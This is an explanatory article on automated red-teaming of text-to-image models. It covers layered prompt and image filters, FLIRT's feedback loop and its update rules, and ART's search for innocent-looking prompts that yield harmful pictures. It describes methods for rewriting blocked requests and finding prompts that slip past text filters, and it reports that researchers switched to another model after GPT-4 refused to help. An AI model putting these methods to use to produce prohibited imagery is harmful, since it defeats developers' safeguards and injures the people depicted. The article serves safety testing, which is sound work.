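# Using language models to red-team text-to-image models

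## How image generators are guarded and how language models test them

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Companies that offer these models prohibit some kinds of pictures, such as gore, hateful imagery and sexual images of real people, and use guardrails (filters and special training) to keep the models from producing them. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail anyway, so that its developer can measure and fix the failures. People once did all of this searching by hand. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models, the type of program behind ChatGPT, which can write thousands of test prompts and adjust them based on the results.

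### From prompt to picture

Many image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. *ART* (2024), a paper on automated red-teaming, describes the widely used model Stable Diffusion this way. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* documentation describes the parts of a newer model. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, a neural network with 32 billion parameters uses them to guide each step, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. The company's sample code runs 50 steps. OpenAI instead built image generation directly into its language model GPT-4o, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025).

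The starting noise is random, so the same prompt gives a different picture on every run, and a prompt that gave nine harmless pictures may give a harmful one on the tenth. The model also uses patterns from its training pictures to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open, such as faces, clothes and background activity, so the picture can contain things nobody asked for.

### Where a system can stop a bad picture

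A deployed generator has three chances to prevent a prohibited picture: before the model runs, inside the model, and after the picture exists.

The prompt filter acts before the image generator runs. OpenAI's 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card*, a report on the model's safety tests, described classifiers (models that sort text into allowed and disallowed), lists of blocked terms, and a step in which ChatGPT rewrote the user's prompt. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model was comparing each request with the company's policies. Filtering prompts saves compute because a refused request never reaches the generator, but the filter can't check the picture itself. Filters can also produce very different results. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project in which Google collected risky prompts from the public, ran two open-source text classifiers on its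 collection. One marked 0.26% of the prompts as unsafe and the other 55%.

Developers can partly guard a model through its training. Black Forest Labs removed pornographic material from the training pictures of FLUX.2, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower task) to suppress certain concepts. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that the fine-tuning cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. These figures are the company's own summary of tests by an outside firm, Cinder. The tests covered unlawful sexual imagery but not violence or hate.

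*Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025), which proposes a rival method, lists several drawbacks of defences inside the model. Fine-tuning a model to remove a concept can damage other things it has learned, and the result does not carry over to the next model. A developer can instead steer each picture away from unsafe content while the model generates it, but this relies on what the model already recognises as unsafe, so it adapts poorly to new threats. Safety training has one advantage over filters when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files. A person who runs the model at home can leave out the filters, whatever the licence requires, but the safety training comes with the files. Black Forest Labs did not directly measure how well that training survives deliberate modification.

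The image filter inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) measures in unusual detail how this filter works alongside the other layers. OpenAI gave its generator 3,112 prompts designed to produce violations, had a grading model judge each picture ten times, and checked which of the violating pictures each filter would have caught. It tested both the standard "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request first. Thinking mode produced so few violations on the first run that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough.

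| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by at least one filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed violations as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

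In instant mode, the prompt filter caught 60 violations that the image filter missed, so having both is worthwhile. Of the 685 violations, 27 got past both filters, compared with about 20 expected if the filters had failed independently. This hints that some cases are hard for either kind of filter.

Thinking mode achieves nearly the same end result in a different way. OpenAI trained it to turn a prohibited request into a harmless picture, so far fewer violations reached the filters. The filters then caught a smaller share of what remained (87.5%, compared with 96.1%), perhaps because the requests that got past the training also looked more innocent. The last row of the table shows that this lower percentage doesn't make thinking mode less safe overall.

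The balance between the layers also depends on the subject. In OpenAI's tests of one version of Images 2.5, the filters blocked 89.1% of attempts at sexual pictures, and another 10.4% ended in a harmless picture. For political pictures, 9.2% of attempts were blocked and 90.4% ended in a harmless picture. *A Safety Report*, a January 2026 evaluation of seven AI systems, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro tends to soften a risky prompt without telling the user, while Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, either blocks the request or lets a highly toxic picture through. On one public set of test prompts, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results and 40% of Seedream's were safe. Comparing these figures with OpenAI's 99% means very little, because the prompts and graders were different.

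Stricter guardrails also block more legitimate requests. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generation in 2025, the prompt and image filters alone kept 95.5% of results within policy, and the system fulfilled 94.1% of permitted requests. When the chatbot could also refuse requests, the share of results within policy rose to 97.1%, but the share of permitted requests fulfilled fell to 85.6%.

### Why people cannot do all the testing

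OpenAI's users create 4 billion pictures a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). A hundred testers who each looked at 1,000 pictures a day would review half a million in a working week, one for every 8,000 that users create. Covering the possible prompts is even harder. Fifty subjects, fifty actions, fifty places and fifty styles combine into 6.25 million prompts, and ordinary language has far more than fifty of each.

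In *FLIRT*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) describe human testing as expensive and impossible to scale. *ART* adds that an open project can hardly protect its participants' well-being, and that reviewers from different cultures may judge the same picture differently.

The idea of using a second model to search for prompts that cause failures comes from work on chatbots. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. They had Gopher write half a million questions from a one-line instruction that did not mention anything offensive. The chatbot answered each question, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained to recognise offensive text judged the answers. It flagged 18,444 of them, or 3.7%, as offensive. The human-written collection that the researchers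 used for comparison held 2,598 questions.

The researchers then tried to raise the failure rate by showing the question-writing model earlier questions that had worked, or by fine-tuning it on them. The most effective method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when the judge rated an answer as offensive and penalized it for straying too far from its original way of writing. With a weak penalty, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive answer, but 78% of those questions contained the same word. The model had found one trick and kept using it, so its questions were a poor survey of the chatbot's weaknesses despite the high failure rate.

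Perez and colleagues did not present the method as a replacement for human testers. Of the human-written questions, 36% were offensive in themselves, against 2.3% of those that Gopher wrote from the plain instruction, so the two sets explored different kinds of failure. A language model also seldom writes about topics that its training data neglected. If half a million questions turn up no failure of a given kind, the chatbot is probably safe on similar questions, but the result is little evidence of how it handles questions the model would never write.

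### The loop

Mehrabi and colleagues carried the method over to image generators. An image generator makes judging harder, because something now has to look at the picture. The usual solution is an image classifier or a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes pictures as input. Otherwise the procedure is much the same:

1. A tester writes a helper prompt, the instructions for the language model that will compose the tests. That model is the prompt writer.
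2. The prompt writer composes a test prompt.
3. The target system, meaning the image generator together with its filters, produces a picture or refuses.
4. A judge decides whether the picture is a violation.
5. The verdict goes back to the prompt writer as feedback, and the next round begins.

All of this can work as black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the target system's inputs and outputs, so an outside researcher can run the loop on a commercial product. FLIRT, ART, ADVPIE, Seed2Harvest, GenBreak, DREAM and RISE are the main published cases of language models helping to test image generators this way.

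Much of the tester's skill goes into writing the helper prompt, which can include five kinds of information. To illustrate them with an invented, harmless example, say a developer suspects that its generator always draws the same group of people when the prompt names no religion or gender. Perez and colleagues ran a similar search on their chatbot, looking for groups that it discussed more offensively than others on average.

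| Kind of information | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the prompt writer should produce | Short descriptions of everyday scenes with one person in them |
| Harm category | Which failure the test is looking for | One-sided depiction of gender or religion |
| Examples | What a good test prompt looks like | "A nurse writing notes", "a guest at a wedding" |
| Constraints | What a test prompt must not contain | Any word that gives away gender or religion |
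| Feedback | What happened in earlier rounds | Which scenes produced one-sided pictures |

The prompt writer might begin with fifty scenes. The generator draws each scene twenty times, and a vision-language model notes for every picture whether the person appears to be a man or a woman and whether religious dress or symbols are visible. The tester has to define a violation over the whole batch of twenty, for instance as nineteen or more pictures showing the same gender, because there is nothing wrong with a single picture of a female nurse. A generator that chose men and women with equal probability would produce such a batch about once in 25,000 prompts, so even a few among fifty scenes would be strong evidence of a skew.

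If the images of nurses and wedding guests come out one-sided and those of shoppers do not, the helper prompt for the next round includes that result, and the prompt writer proposes more scenes from hospitals and ceremonies. After several rounds, the developer can see where the skew is worst, which a fixed list of fifty prompts would not have shown. But the judge's errors carry over into the results. For example, a vision-language model that takes every headscarf for a religious symbol will report a pattern that comes partly from its own mistake.

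### Misuse and accident

Testers can use the same loop to answer two different questions, and published success rates are easy to misread without knowing which one they asked. One is what a determined misuser could obtain. Such a person wants a particular picture, rewords the request after every refusal and needs to succeed only once. Deng and Chen (2023) tested this situation by using helper prompts to have a language model rewrite requests that image services had blocked.

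Testers may also want to know what an ordinary user could receive by accident. *ART* gathered harmless prompts from Lexica, a public gallery of AI pictures and their prompts, and found that some had produced bloody scenes or naked bodies. Researchers call prompts that read as harmless but lead to harmful pictures implicitly adversarial. A prompt filter does little against them because the text contains nothing objectionable, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many innocent requests. Preventing these pictures therefore depends on the model's training and the image filter.

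*ART* treats accidents as a more important problem than misuse because the vast majority of users mean no harm. This is a fair point about how many people are exposed, but it ignores how much damage each case does. Someone who gets an unwanted gory picture can delete it, whereas someone misusing the model may make hundreds of fake sexual images of a real person and publish them. Developers need to test for both problems, and the tests differ. A misuse test should be as aggressive as a real attack, and even one success is informative. An accident test should use prompts that people might plausibly type and measure how often they produce unsafe images. Neither test gives the rate of violations in everyday use unless its prompts resemble everyday prompts. OpenAI warns that the prompts behind its Images 2.0 figures don't resemble everyday ones.

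### Counting successes

The main measure in most of this research is the attack success rate, the share of tests that count as violations. This rate depends on what the researchers treat as one test. Suppose each picture generated from a certain prompt has a 20% chance of being a violation. If each picture is a test, the expected success rate is 20%. If the tester instead draws four pictures per prompt and counts the prompt as a success when any of them is a violation, the expected rate is 59% for the same generator.

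The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Mehrabi and colleagues used two image classifiers and counted a success when either one flagged the picture, which gives a higher rate than requiring both to flag it. Judges also make mistakes. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), three automated judges agreed with human labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the same 400 pictures.

Precision and recall describe the two ways a judge can go wrong. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Recall is the share of the true violations that it flags. Take 1,000 pictures of which 100 are violations, and a judge that flags 120 pictures, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80 out of 120, or 67%, and its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The researchers would report a success rate of 12% when the true rate is 10%. In general,

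$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

so a judge that raises many false alarms inflates the result, and one that overlooks violations deflates it. The two errors can also cancel out, leaving a correct total that rests on many wrong verdicts.

Precision and recall also apply to guardrails. The 96.1% in OpenAI's table is the combined recall of its two filters. OpenAI did not report their precision, so the table does not show how many acceptable pictures the filters would have blocked.

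A violation rate depends on the set of test prompts, even when the judge and the unit of counting are fixed. In the Images 2.0 system card, the model in instant mode let through violations on 0.9% of the test prompts. When OpenAI used Images 2.0 as the baseline for Images 2.5 a few months later, its rate was 1.64%. The two versions of Images 2.5 had rates of 1.09% and 1.41% on that later test, and neither difference from the baseline was statistically significant. Compared with the 0.9% from the earlier card, both versions would have looked worse than Images 2.0.

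## FLIRT: learning from each success through examples

Reinforcement learning made the prompt writer of Perez and colleagues more effective, but it takes a lot of computing because it adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). In 2023 a team at Amazon published FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming), which needs less computing because it doesn't change the weights. When a test prompt produces an unsafe picture, that prompt can become one of the examples in the helper prompt, and the prompt writer imitates it in the next round.

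This works because a language model tends to continue patterns in its input. Given the list "a red kite over a beach", "a red bus in the rain", "a red door in the snow", it will probably add another red object in another setting, although nobody stated the rule. If the tester swaps in three blue objects, the next one will probably be blue. Researchers call this in-context learning. Its effect lasts only while the examples stay in the input, whereas *GenBreak* (2025) and Li, Wang and colleagues' *DREAM* (2025) train the weights of the model that writes the prompts.

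FLIRT's success rates are too old to show how often current products fail. Mehrabi and colleagues presented the work at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2024, but the image generators they attacked date from 2022 and their main prompt writer from 2021. Researchers were still using FLIRT as a point of comparison in September 2026, though, and its experiments clearly show that a prompt writer that learns from success tends to repeat it, a problem that affects every automated search of this kind.

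### One iteration

The helper prompt contains an instruction and four example prompts. People write the first four examples, choosing prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures. In each iteration, the prompt writer composes a new prompt of the same kind, the image generator makes a picture from it, and two image classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, each estimate the probability that the picture is unsafe. An estimate above 0.5 from either classifier counts as a success. The examples can change only after a success, when an update rule determines whether the new prompt replaces one of the four.

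The prompt writer chooses its words partly at random, so it can produce a different prompt next time even if the examples haven't changed.

Perez and colleagues had already used successful prompts as examples, in a method they called stochastic few-shot generation. Their prompt writer first produced a large pool of questions from the plain instruction. They then drew examples for a second batch at random from this pool, with weights that strongly favoured successful questions. A question that the judge scored at 0.9 was about 150 times as likely to be drawn as one scored at 0.4. But successes from the second batch did not go back into the pool, so the pool never improved. If the first batch contained nothing that worked well, the weighting could not help. FLIRT can start from a mediocre example, find something slightly better, and use that to look for something better still.

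### Four rules for updating the examples

The simplest rule is first in, first out. Each new success joins the end of the list and the oldest example drops off the front. After four successes, none of the human-written prompts remain, so the prompt writer imitates only its own earlier output and can drift away from what the testers wanted to examine.

Last in, first out prevents this by changing only one of the four examples. Each new success replaces the previous one, and the other three examples stay for the whole run. The prompts keep to the original subject, but a weak success can replace a strong one, and the prompt writer's examples never include more than one of its own successes at a time.

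The scoring rule keeps whichever list of examples has the highest total score. For a list $X$,

$$\text{Score}(X) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, O_i(X)$$

where each $O_i$ is an objective and $\lambda_i$ is the weight that the tester gives it. Mehrabi and colleagues defined three objectives:

- **Effectiveness** adds up the probabilities that the two classifiers gave to each example's picture.
- **Diversity** compares every pair of examples and adds up how different they are. A separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the difference is one minus the similarity of the two lists.
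- **Low toxicity** adds up one minus the toxicity of each example's text, as rated by Perspective API, a Google service for detecting abusive comments.

Suppose effectiveness is the only objective and the four examples have invented scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 2.8. A new prompt succeeds with a score of 0.6. Replacing the 0.4 raises the total to 3.0, while replacing any other example lowers it, so the new list is 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. A new prompt with a score of 0.3 would have changed nothing. When the total is a simple sum of the examples' scores, the program only has to compare the new prompt with the weakest example. Diversity depends on pairs of examples, so if diversity also has a weight in the total, the program must calculate the total for the current list and for each of the four possible replacements.

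The fourth rule combines scoring with last in, first out. A new success replaces the most recent one only if this improves the score. A very strong prompt could then stay in place indefinitely, so the program forces a replacement after four iterations without a change.

### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote the prompts. Mehrabi and colleagues ran each rule for 1,000 iterations from each of three sets of seed prompts. The sets covered the same broad range of harms, including violence, hate and self-harm, but differed in detail. The targets were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four variants of Safe Stable Diffusion, each steering pictures away from unsafe content more strongly than the last. The table gives the share of pictures that at least one classifier marked as unsafe, averaged over the three seed sets, with the share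 of unique prompts in brackets.

| Target | First in, first out | Last in, first out | Scoring | Scoring with last in, first out | Earlier few-shot method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 54.2% (40.3%) | 63.1% (94.2%) | 85.2% (57.1%) | 69.7% (97.3%) | 33.6% (97.8%) |
| Safe, weak | 61.6% (46.9%) | 61.3% (96.6%) | 79.4% (71.6%) | 68.2% (97.1%) | 34.4% (97.3%) |
| Safe, medium | 54.7% (66.8%) | 49.8% (96.8%) | 90.8% (30.8%) | 56.3% (95.1%) | 23.9% (98.7%) |
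| Safe, strong | 67.3% (33.3%) | 38.8% (96.3%) | 84.6% (38.1%) | 41.8% (91.9%) | 18.6% (99.1%) |
| Safe, maximum | 46.7% (47.3%) | 33.3% (97.2%) | 41.0% (88.8%) | 34.6% (96.8%) | 14.1% (98.0%) |

The scoring rule, here with effectiveness as its only objective, had the highest success rate on four of the five targets. On plain Stable Diffusion it reached 85.2%, against 33.6% for the earlier few-shot method. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier method because its first batch here contained 1,000 prompts, while Perez and colleagues had drawn on half a million. The experiment shows that FLIRT is more effective with a small number of prompts, but it didn't test the earlier method at its original scale.

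First in, first out did better than scoring on the safest variant, 46.7% to 41.0%. I don't think a developer should choose between the rules based on this difference, because the standard deviation across the three seed sets was 21.4 percentage points for first in, first out and 11.9 for scoring.

The results depended heavily on the starting examples. With the first seed set, the scoring rule reached 93.2% on plain Stable Diffusion. Making the examples less descriptive lowered the rate to 79.3%, and making the instruction less descriptive lowered it to 69.5%. Another test varied how many of the four seed prompts produced unsafe pictures. With none, the scoring rule still passed 40%, and with two it passed 90%. So the loop can improve a lot on poor seed prompts, but a tester who writes better ones will report a higher failure rate for the same generator.

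The successful prompts often worked on other variants too. Of the prompts that the scoring rule found on plain Stable Diffusion, 54.7% also worked on the safest variant. Of those it found on the safest variant, 86.7% also worked on plain Stable Diffusion. A developer can therefore reuse one model's test prompts on its successor, though a low success rate may only mean that the prompts are suited to the older model.

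### Why effectiveness and diversity pull apart

Surprisingly, the scoring rule in the table succeeded more often against the medium-strength safe variant (90.8%) than against the model with no added protection (85.2%). Chance may explain part of this, since there were only three seed sets. But only 30.8% of the prompts in the medium row were unique, so the prompt writer had found some prompts that worked and kept resubmitting them. The success rate therefore depends on which prompts the search settled on as well as on how resistant the generator is.

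The scoring rule encourages this. When effectiveness is the only objective, a near-copy of the 0.9 prompt is likely to score close to 0.9, so it will replace the weakest example. Another copy can then replace the next weakest. Soon the list holds four versions of one idea, and a model that imitates its examples will write a fifth. A different kind of prompt has little chance of entering because the copies have raised the score it has to beat. Luck can make this worse. The program stores the score from a single picture, so a prompt that produced one unusually bad picture can stay on the list long after an average picture would have disqualified it.

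The most extreme case came from a test with a different prompt writer, the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM. Against the weak safe variant, the scoring rule reached 86.6% with 3.9% unique prompts, or about 39 different prompts in 1,000 iterations.

Such a result is a poor measure of coverage, meaning how many of the generator's different weaknesses the test has found. Suppose a tester submits one prompt 1,000 times and gets 866 unsafe pictures. The developer now knows that prompt's failure rate to within about two percentage points, but nothing about any other prompt. One repair might remove all 866 failures and leave every other weakness in place.

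The ranking of the rules changes when we count different successful prompts instead of successful pictures. On plain Stable Diffusion, the scoring rule averaged 852 successes per 1,000 iterations but produced only 571 different prompts. Since 148 iterations failed, at most 148 of those prompts never worked, which leaves between 423 and 571 that worked at least once. The combined rule, scoring with last in, first out, found between 670 and 697, even though its success rate was 15 percentage points lower. The gap is wider on the medium variant, where the scoring rule found at most 308 different successful prompts and the combined rule found at least 514. The scoring rule is therefore a poor choice for a developer who wants many distinct failures to repair, despite having the highest success rate.

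Other researchers have met the same problem with chatbots. *DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that optimising only for successful attacks often leads to mode collapse, where a model produces a narrow range of outputs. Perez and colleagues found that plain generation, few-shot generation and reinforcement learning each balanced difficulty and diversity differently, and none beat another on both.

A tester can give diversity a weight to counteract the collapse. Go back to the invented list with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, and suppose that any two of these examples differ by 0.7. The list has six pairs, so its diversity is 4.2. The new prompt, which scores 0.6, is a close paraphrase of the 0.9 example and differs from it by only 0.1, but it differs from the others by 0.7. Replacing the 0.4 with it raises effectiveness by 0.2 and lowers diversity by 0.6. If effectiveness has a weight of 1 and diversity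 a weight of $\lambda$, the replacement improves the total only when

$$0.2 > 0.6\,\lambda, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With a larger weight, the paraphrase stays out and the weaker but more distinctive prompt stays in. As expected, when Mehrabi and colleagues raised the weight, the share of unique prompts rose and the success rate fell.

However, the diversity objective compares the four current examples only with one another, not with the hundreds of prompts that the system has already tried. A prompt from 200 iterations ago can therefore count as new again once similar prompts have left the list. A tester who cares about coverage would want to compare each new prompt with the whole history of the run.

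The severity of the conflict between the two goals also depends on the model writing the prompts. With Falcon, a 7-billion-parameter model, the scoring rule reached 95.4% on the weak safe variant, with 90.5% of prompts unique, and 82.2% on plain Stable Diffusion, with 98.1% unique. Perhaps a more capable model can vary a successful idea where a weaker one copies it. The evidence is thin, because the researchers ran Falcon with only one seed set, and its share of unique prompts dropped to 34.0% on the safest variant.

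"Unique" is also a generous standard, since a prompt can differ from an earlier one by a few words and still describe much the same picture. When Li and colleagues reran FLIRT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, they used a stricter measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of prompts, where 1 would mean that all were identical. In the test for sexual images, FLIRT had a success rate of 91.8%, but its similarity of 0.77 was the highest of the eleven methods and datasets compared. Two collections of human-written prompts had lower similarities, 0.49 and 0.53, but also lower success rates, 51.5% and 28.3%.

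### Does feedback from images make prompts more explicit?

Another criticism of FLIRT is that its prompts become highly toxic. *ART* attributes this to feedback that comes only from the images. A picture's score doesn't depend on whether the prompt was innocent or explicit, and asking directly for a harmful picture is often the easiest way to get one. But an explicit prompt tells a developer little about how innocent prompts produce harmful pictures by accident, and a text filter will probably block it. The *ART* researchers found all the FLIRT prompts they examined harmful, so they left FLIRT out of their comparison.

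Mehrabi and colleagues tested a remedy by giving low toxicity a weight of 0.5 alongside effectiveness and rerunning the scoring rule with the first seed set.

| Target | Toxic prompts, effectiveness only | Toxic prompts, with low-toxicity weight | Success rate, effectiveness only | Success rate, with low-toxicity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 82.7% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 53.6% |
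| Safe, weak | 43.6% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| Safe, medium | 11.5% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 72.7% |
| Safe, strong | 1.2% | 0.5% | 86.8% | 70.0% |
| Safe, maximum | 18.8% | 1.8% | 36.2% | 21.6% |

The objection describes the default behaviour on plain Stable Diffusion well, where more than four in five prompts were toxic. Adding the extra objective nearly eliminated toxic prompts but lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points. Against the weak safe variant, the success rate rose instead, which is hard to explain except as luck in where a single run settled.

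The low rates in the second column are harder to interpret. With feedback from images alone, only 1.2% of the prompts against the strong variant were rated toxic, which seems to contradict *ART*. But Perspective API detects abusive language, and a plain description of a bloody scene isn't abusive, so some of the prompts it passed may have been explicit requests for violent pictures. The experiment shows that FLIRT can optimise for a property of the text as well as the image, but the toxicity scores don't show whether the resulting prompts would look harmless to a person.

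Li and colleagues' rerun gives the objection some support. They put a text filter in front of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and treated the two as one system. FLIRT's success rate fell from 91.8% to 8.5% for sexual images and from 74.4% to 16.7% for violent ones. The loop could in principle have adapted, since a blocked prompt produces no unsafe picture and so never becomes an example, but FLIRT registers a refusal only as a failed prompt, which gives the prompt writer no hint that the wording was the problem.

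Two other criticisms in *ART* are weaker. FLIRT needs only the finished picture, but *ART* groups it with methods that need gradients from the image generator, which can't be calculated without access to the model's internals. *ART* also describes FLIRT as limited to "not-safe-for-work" images, although the seed prompts covered seven categories of harm and a tester can change them.

In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) modified FLIRT to give it a better chance in a comparison with their own system, ADVPIE. They changed its score to penalize harmful text in prompts and replaced GPT-Neo with a newer 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a success only if the prompt also passed OpenAI's text moderation. An automated judge based on Google's Gemma model put FLIRT's success rate at 50.1% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and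 49.3% on FLUX.1-schnell, both newer image generators. So three years after its publication, FLIRT's basic loop could still find prompts that passed a text filter and worked on much better generators.

Human annotators counted far fewer of the attacks as successful than Gemma did. For each generator, three annotators judged whether 220 of FLIRT's prompts looked benign and whether the resulting pictures were harmful. For FLUX.1-schnell, a majority agreed on both points in only 5.0% of cases, and at least one annotator did in 30.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Gemma's, because the automated test allowed three pictures per prompt, and some of the disagreement may be about the prompts rather than the pictures. Still, the drop from about half to 5% is large enough to matter.

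FLIRT's prompts also transferred poorly to commercial products. Li and colleagues ran the system against their own filters, then submitted 50 of its prompts to four online services. People rated 2.8% of the attempts on DALL·E 3 as successful, 10.0% on Midjourney, 15.7% on DeepAI and 30.6% on Ideogram. FLIRT received no feedback from these services, so the test measured only how well a finished set of prompts transfers. Running the loop directly on one of the services might have found more successful prompts.

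## ART and ADVPIE: finding harmless prompts that produce harmful images

Guanlin Li and four colleagues in Singapore and China presented *ART* (Automatic Red-Teaming) at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. In ART, a test succeeds only if the prompt is judged safe and the picture is harmful, whereas FLIRT by default puts no condition on the prompt. In 2026, Ma and colleagues adopted the same two conditions for ADVPIE, which searches for prompts without training any model.

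### Protecting people who mean no harm

Most earlier tests of image generators simulated a malicious user, whereas *ART* looks for harmful pictures that ordinary users could receive by accident. The models it tested have millions of downloads a month, so even rare failures reach many people. OpenAI's users create 4 billion pictures each week. If one in 100,000 were unexpectedly harmful, that would be 40,000 harmful pictures a week.

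A harmless prompt can produce a harmful image even when the prompt filter works correctly. For example, someone might ask for a street after a storm and get a picture with dead bodies in it. Nothing in the prompt should have been rejected. The generator added the bodies, perhaps because its training pictures of wrecked streets often contained them. This differs from a disguised request for a gory picture that gets past the filter, because a better filter could have recognised that request.

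A better prompt filter would not help, because it makes one decision per prompt while the pictures vary. If one storm picture in ten contains bodies, blocking the prompt prevents nine acceptable pictures for every harmful one. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) makes a similar criticism of systems that rewrite prompts based only on the text, which miss prompts of this kind and alter others that would have been fine. Changing the prompt can prevent the harm, but only after the pictures are checked, as in the paper's own method, where a vision-language model examines the pictures a prompt produces and revises the prompt accordingly.

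### How ART divides the work

ART uses two models for the search. The writer, a fine-tuned version of Meta's language model Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, composes the prompts. The guide, a similarly sized, fine-tuned version of the vision-language model LLaVA, gives the writer advice based on the resulting images.

Each run starts with a fixed, harmless caption about a cat, a harm category, and a list of keywords for that category. The writer rewrites the caption to suit the category, and the generator draws a picture from the new prompt. The guide receives the prompt and picture and suggests changes to bring the picture closer to the category. The writer applies the suggestions, and the next round begins. After 50 rounds, a separate group of detectors judges all the prompts and pictures.

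ART does not use those detectors in its search. In FLIRT, the classifiers' scores decide which examples the prompt writer imitates, so the search can come to exploit the classifiers' mistakes. The disadvantage of ART's approach is that its writer gets no signal during a run when a prompt succeeds. The writer also sees only its latest prompt, so it can move away from a good one and never return to it.

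*ART* argues that a single vision-language model would need better training data and more parameters, because it would have to understand the picture, know what each category of harm looks like and write a new prompt that still reads as harmless. With two models, the guide only has to describe useful changes and the writer only has to rewrite the prompt to include them. A developer can also read the guide's advice to see how a prompt changed from round to round. This reasoning is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare the pair with a single model, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

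### Training data from a public gallery

Ordinary models could not do either job well enough, so *ART* built its own training data from Lexica, a public gallery of AI pictures and prompts. It used 81 keywords in seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity) and collected 1,000 prompts for each keyword, along with their pictures. It then removed every prompt flagged by any of three text detectors, and kept only the remaining pictures that at least one of three image detectors flagged.

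The seven categories contain 15,607 entries, from 1,075 for sexual content to 3,679 for shocking content. Many prompts appear in more than one category, so only 8,183 are unique. The prompts come from searches for harmful themes, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often a typical prompt produces a harmful image.

The researchers then turned these pairs into training examples. They took two prompts from different categories and had a larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, explain how to change one into the other. GPT-4 and most of the other models they tried refused because of the subject matter. As a harmless example, suppose the target category is loneliness and the two prompts are "a picnic by a lake" and "an empty harbour in fog". Llama 3 might advise removing the people and dulling the light. The guide learns to give this advice when shown the picnic picture and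 its prompt. The writer learns to produce the harbour prompt from the picnic prompt and the guide's advice.

Each model trained on about 30,000 such examples, and training both took 22 hours on four graphics cards. The pair can then test any image generator without further training.

The writer learns only from prompts that three text detectors accepted, which include harmful prompts that all three missed. The training doesn't separate these from the harmless ones, so the writer may partly learn to write harmful prompts that the detectors miss. The researchers reduced this problem by adding one text detector (Meta's Llama Guard 2) and three image detectors for the final judging.

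The writer model also learned the prejudices of the gallery's users. Its prompts for hate tend to involve particular countries and religions, and most of its prompts for violence and illegal activity involve particular races. *ART* acknowledges that these easily found prompts could hide deeper weaknesses in a generator.

### Results on three open models

The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion XL without their safety filters, to measure the models themselves. Five runs in each of the seven categories gave 1,785 prompts per model. Each model generated five images for every prompt that all four text detectors accepted, and the prompt counted as a success if any of the six image detectors flagged at least one of them. Of all prompts, 56.25% succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.87% on 2.1 and 63.31% on XL.

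For comparison, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts from three other sources. The first was ordinary photo captions from MSCOCO, a dataset used to train and test image models. The second was Groot, which rewrites openly harmful prompts to look harmless. The third was Curiosity, which trains a prompt writer by reinforcement learning. The table combines ART's seven categories and does the same for Groot's.

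| Source of prompts | Prompts | Accepted as safe | Successes | Share of all prompts | Share of accepted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo captions | 255 | 248 | 16 | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Groot | 231 | 101 | 70 | 30.3% | 69.3% |
| Curiosity | 255 | 231 | 113 | 44.3% | 48.9% |
| ART | 1,785 | 1,563 | 1,004 | 56.2% | 64.2% |

ART has the highest success rate across all prompts, but Groot's is slightly higher among prompts that the detectors accepted as harmless. ART beats Groot overall because the detectors accepted 88% of its prompts and only 44% of Groot's. Groot was also at a disadvantage because the researchers reused prompts that its creators had written for DALL·E 3 and Midjourney.

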